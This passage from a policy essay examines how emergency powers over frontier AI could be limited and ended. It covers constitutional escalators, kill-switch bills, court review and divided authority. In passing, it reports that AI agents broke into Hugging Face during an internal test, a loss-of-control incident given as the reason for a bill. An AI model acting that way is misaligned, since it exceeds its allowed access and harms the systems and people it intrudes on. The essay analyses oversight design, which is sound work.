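South Africa's constitution was the only one Ackerman knew of with an escalator, a rule that requires a larger majority to keep extending an emergency. A simple majority of the National Assembly can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once for up to three months. Every later extension needs 60% of the Assembly. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, 26 more than it needed to extend an emergency alone. The party lost its majority in 2024, so the rule would now be a much stronger check.

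But in March 2020 the South African government responded to COVID-19 under a disaster law instead. That law let a minister extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and the state of disaster lasted until April 2022. The escalator had no effect because the government never used the emergency provisions it applied to.

Poland's constitution lets the president declare an emergency for up to 90 days and extend it only once, for up to 60 days, with the approval of the lower house. Ackerman objected that such a limit applies even if the danger continues, which encourages governments to break the law. In September 2021 Poland declared an emergency along its border with Belarus, where migrants were trying to cross. By the time the extension ran out that winter, parliament had changed the border law to let a minister keep restricting access to the area, so the government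 obeyed the time limit but kept much of the power.

A limit on emergency powers needs to cover other laws that grant similar powers. The American actions against AI companies in 2026 relied on export and procurement laws, so even a perfect rule for ending declared emergencies would not have applied to them.

### Should officials break the law openly?

Oren Gross, a law professor, worries that laws written for emergencies gradually become normal. In 2003 he proposed leaving the law unchanged and said that officials facing a grave danger should sometimes break it openly, admit what they had done, and let the public judge them. Legislators could approve the action afterwards, for example by protecting the officials from lawsuits. If they did not, the officials could be prosecuted, sued for damages or dismissed.

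The proposal addresses Justice Jackson's worry about the loaded weapon, because a later government has no ruling to cite if nobody calls the measure lawful. In the return condition, Gross wants p, the chance of a penalty, to stay well above zero even for an official who acted in good faith.

It is difficult to get an independent judgement of how emergency power is used. In April 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review a detention, without asking Congress. Congress did not pass a law authorizing suspension until March 1863. The war was still going on, and legislators who wanted to win it could hardly repudiate the president running it. Later presidents could also cite Lincoln's action and the approval he received, so a precedent can form without a court ruling.

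Prosecution has been a less credible threat to American presidents since 2024, when the Supreme Court gave them broad immunity for official acts. The public also cannot judge an action without knowing the reasons for it. The government never published the evidence behind its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, so voters could not have used Gross's method to approve or condemn it.

Ackerman agrees with Gross that emergency measures can become normal, but thinks better political checks can reduce the risk. Ackerman's approach seems safer where a legislature can meet within days. Gross may still offer the best available description of what should happen when an official has to act within hours and no law covers the danger.

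### Do legal limits give way in a crisis?

Posner and Vermeule, who doubt that emergencies work as a ratchet, are also sceptical about legal limits on emergency power. Legislators and judges know less than the executive, act more slowly, and do not want to be blamed if they block a measure and another attack follows. So they tend to approve what the executive asks for and to read inconvenient rules loosely. On this view, elections and public opinion restrain a president more than statutes do.

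Congress hardly used the National Emergencies Act for forty years, which supports the view that political opposition, rather than law, limits emergency power. South Korea's martial law in 2024 is harder to reconcile with that view. Public opposition mattered a great deal that night, but so did the rule that let a majority of the National Assembly end martial law. Lawmakers knew what they had to do, and soldiers and officials knew what would make further orders illegal. A legal rule can help political resistance by giving many people the same clear test of when to stop obeying.

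In the largest dataset, which Bjørnskov and colleagues studied, governments complied with the constitution in about 86% of emergency declarations. That share is too high for governments to be simply ignoring the rules, although some may have complied because their rules were easy to satisfy. But autocratic governments violated the constitution more often, which suggests that limits are weakest where people need them most.

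Their data include only emergencies that governments declared, so they don't show how many a second chamber prevented. They found that declarations were more often unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This looks worse for Ackerman, because the extra check could seem to cause more lawbreaking, but the same pattern can appear when the check prevents many unjustified emergencies. Suppose 100 governments want to declare an unjustified emergency. Without a second chamber, all 100 declare one, and 10 break some rule. With a second chamber, 40 give up because they expect to lose the vote, and 12 of the remaining 60 act unlawfully. The unlawful share doubles from 10% to 20%, but there are 40 fewer unjustified emergencies.

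Nobody knows whether this happened, because governments rarely announce the emergencies they decided not to declare. The finding is still evidence against assuming that requiring another vote will always lead to another lawful vote. It provides little evidence about rising majorities, since almost no country has tried them.

### Agreements drafted before an AI crisis

Chatham House recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements for an AI crisis, so they do not have to negotiate from scratch. Its precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used mainly in refrigeration. A full draft existed years before governments were politically ready to adopt it. A draft agreement on AI would set the main obligations and how to enforce them, but leave some parts to be adapted to the particular crisis.

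The paper also proposes giving governments domestic contingency powers that start automatically when defined conditions occur. Officials could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system, under judicial limits and strict transparency rules.

Drafting emergency powers in advance helps collective control because people writing in calm times are less frightened and do not know which party will hold the powers when a crisis comes. But officials can also use the drafts to include powers they already wanted. The US Justice Department had sought some of the Patriot Act's powers before September 2001 and got them once the attacks had changed the politics.

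The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft can speed up adoption. It is a weaker guide to ending a power, because governments meant the amendment to last. A draft for an AI emergency would also have to specify how the power ends, because a power does not automatically end when the conditions that triggered it do.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after an AI system's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

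Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that developers would have 15 days to report an incident. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before giving an order, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered.

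Ten deaths are a fairly clear reason to start a shutdown, but the same test cannot show when to end it, because the deaths will still have happened a year later. The bill also covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that outsiders can use. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to the kind of incident that prompted it.

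### A legal process for blocking a model

Anthropic received the government's export order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

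The company had proposed such a law earlier that week. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. It would apply to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for penalties tied to a developer's worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations.

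Anthropic's framework would require an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and it includes procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against too much discretion. Anthropic has an interest in better procedures because it had been in dispute with the government for months. But the proposal looks less self-serving because the law would also bind Anthropic and its largest rivals while exempting small newcomers.

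A block under a law like this could end while the model still has the capability, if the developer improves its safeguards and the agency retests them and allows the release. The agency would therefore decide when the block ends, and it would have more incentive to keep the block than to lift it. It would be easy to blame if it wrongly released a model that helped someone attack a hospital, whereas few people could identify what they lost if it wrongly blocked a model for a year.

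The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* proposes making the government defend any shutdown before a judge. A single designated agency would have to prove its case under explicit criteria, with a faster procedure for imminent danger. Cato admits that strict protection for free speech could slow the response to a real incident.

It also favours a clear threshold, and cites a bill Anthropic had drafted, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is easy to apply after a disaster, but applying it beforehand requires somebody to estimate whether a model might contribute to that much harm, and most of the discretion is in that estimate.

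American surveillance law offers a possible model for urgent cases. The attorney general can authorize some emergency surveillance immediately, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. An emergency order over AI could start at once and lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. Each extension would need new evidence that the danger continued and that a milder measure would not be enough.

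The surveillance court has approved nearly all the applications it has received, but it usually hears only from the government because the target does not know about the surveillance. An AI developer would know about the order and could bring its own experts, so court review may be a better check on AI orders than that record suggests. Judges might still defer to the government, as an appeals court did in September when it upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic. A court is therefore a stronger check if the order expires without its approval than if the developer has to ask it to intervene.

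The June order lasted 18 days without approval from Congress or a judge. Under Ackerman's rule it would have needed a vote by 26 June, and opposition members would have seen the evidence before voting. Officials might then have chosen a narrower measure. Rasser (2026) argued for such a middle course soon afterwards in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Milder measures are also usually easier to end, because an official can relax them one at a time and watch what happens.

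### Who says it is over if the capability remains?

Ackerman pointed out in 2004 that a war on terrorism, unlike a war between states, would have no visible end, because officials could never be sure that the last terrorist group was gone. A lasting AI capability poses the same problem.

The escalator has an advantage here because the power ends when too few legislators vote to continue it, so nobody has to declare that the danger is over. But if the danger is permanent, the escalator only sets a deadline for dealing with it in another way. For AI, then, it would make sense for an emergency power to last as long as a legislature needs to write an ordinary law, rather than as long as the danger lasts. Six months should be enough for Congress to decide who may block a model and on what evidence. Any law it passed would remain in force without an emergency, and voters could read it.

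This would not always reduce state power. France's emergency after the 2015 attacks ended this way, and the police kept several of the emergency powers. But Congress would have to choose the lasting powers openly and could make them narrower than the emergency ones. If Congress could not agree on a law, the emergency power would lapse even though the capability remained.

Orders about particular models could end sooner, with tests such as these:

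- The developer has fixed the weakness, and outside testers have confirmed it.
- Defenders have repaired the systems that the model could attack.
- Other models with the same ability are freely available, so the order no longer protects anyone.

The test about repairs suits hacking abilities best. Anthropic says an early version of Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Software companies can fix a known list of flaws, so a restriction that gives them time to do this can end once they have fixed them. The test would work less well for biological weapons, because people cannot patch their bodies the same way.

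The test about other models matches Anthropic's argument in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The test is a reasonable way to judge whether an order is useful, but it also lets the most careless developer end the restrictions on everyone else.

The Roman separation of roles would help in applying these tests. In June the Commerce Department issued the order, chose who was exempt and decided when to lift it. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the same department. An independent testing body could instead decide whether the conditions for an order still held, and a different department could enforce the order, so that neither would gain much by prolonging the other's work.

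A law would also have to prevent each new model from restarting the time limit. Developers release several powerful models a year, and an official who could treat each one as a separate emergency would never need the 70% vote. A single limit would have to cover the use of the power against all models with similar abilities.

Some measures have no sensible end date. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. A model needs protection from thieves for as long as it is valuable. If a president provided that protection by executive order, he would also decide when it ended, unless Congress or a court intervened. The next president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule, but by then the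 companies might depend on the government's guards and intelligence.

Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress rather than the states to control a technology so central to national security. Because a statute is harder to revoke than an executive order, it has more need of an expiry date. For permanent security work, the date could apply only to the government's authority over a company's decisions, so that the guards stay in place.

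### Dividing the authority

Another approach is to prevent any single body from controlling AI. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a "polycentric" system, with several centres of authority. They count the people, the state, companies and advanced AI systems as four actors in society and want each to check the others. Calling an AI system an actor is contentious, but they mean only that it has power over outcomes, not that it is conscious. Someone who rejects that description could still want authority divided among legislators, courts, companies and the public.

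Leicht, in *Locked Down*, reaches a similar position from the security side. He expects governments to take more control of frontier AI because the dangers are real, and he notes that officials often partly reverse their interventions but "something usually sticks". He therefore wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrate it. A guest post on Noahpinion likewise advises against creating a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

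Whether dividing authority helps to end an emergency power depends on whether the bodies must agree to renew it or agree to end it. Suppose five bodies vote independently, and each has an 80% chance of wanting to keep an AI restriction. If all five must agree to renew the restriction, it has about a 33% chance of surviving. If the same five must all agree to end it, its chance of surviving is more than 99.9%.

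American federalism could easily produce the second arrangement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trump's administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that only Congress can do so. The leading House bill may now let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones.

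This would limit Washington's control over AI, but it could make a shutdown harder to end. A developer that could not separate one state's users from another's might have to turn a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. If several states issued emergency shutdown orders, the model would then stay offline until the last state withdrew its order.

Foreign governments could provide a different kind of check. If British and American testers examined the same model, an American official would find it harder to exaggerate the danger. But the American review framework is unpublished, and one of the open questions Conner lists is whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the American government would be the only one able to judge whether its own restrictions were still necessary.

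Rules that make restrictions easy to end are risky if the danger is real, and how risky depends on how people get access to the model. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, a government that lifts a restriction too early can impose it again the next day, but if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. So an order against a hosted model could safely lapse after a week unless a judge approves it, while an order against publishing a model might reasonably last longer between reviews.
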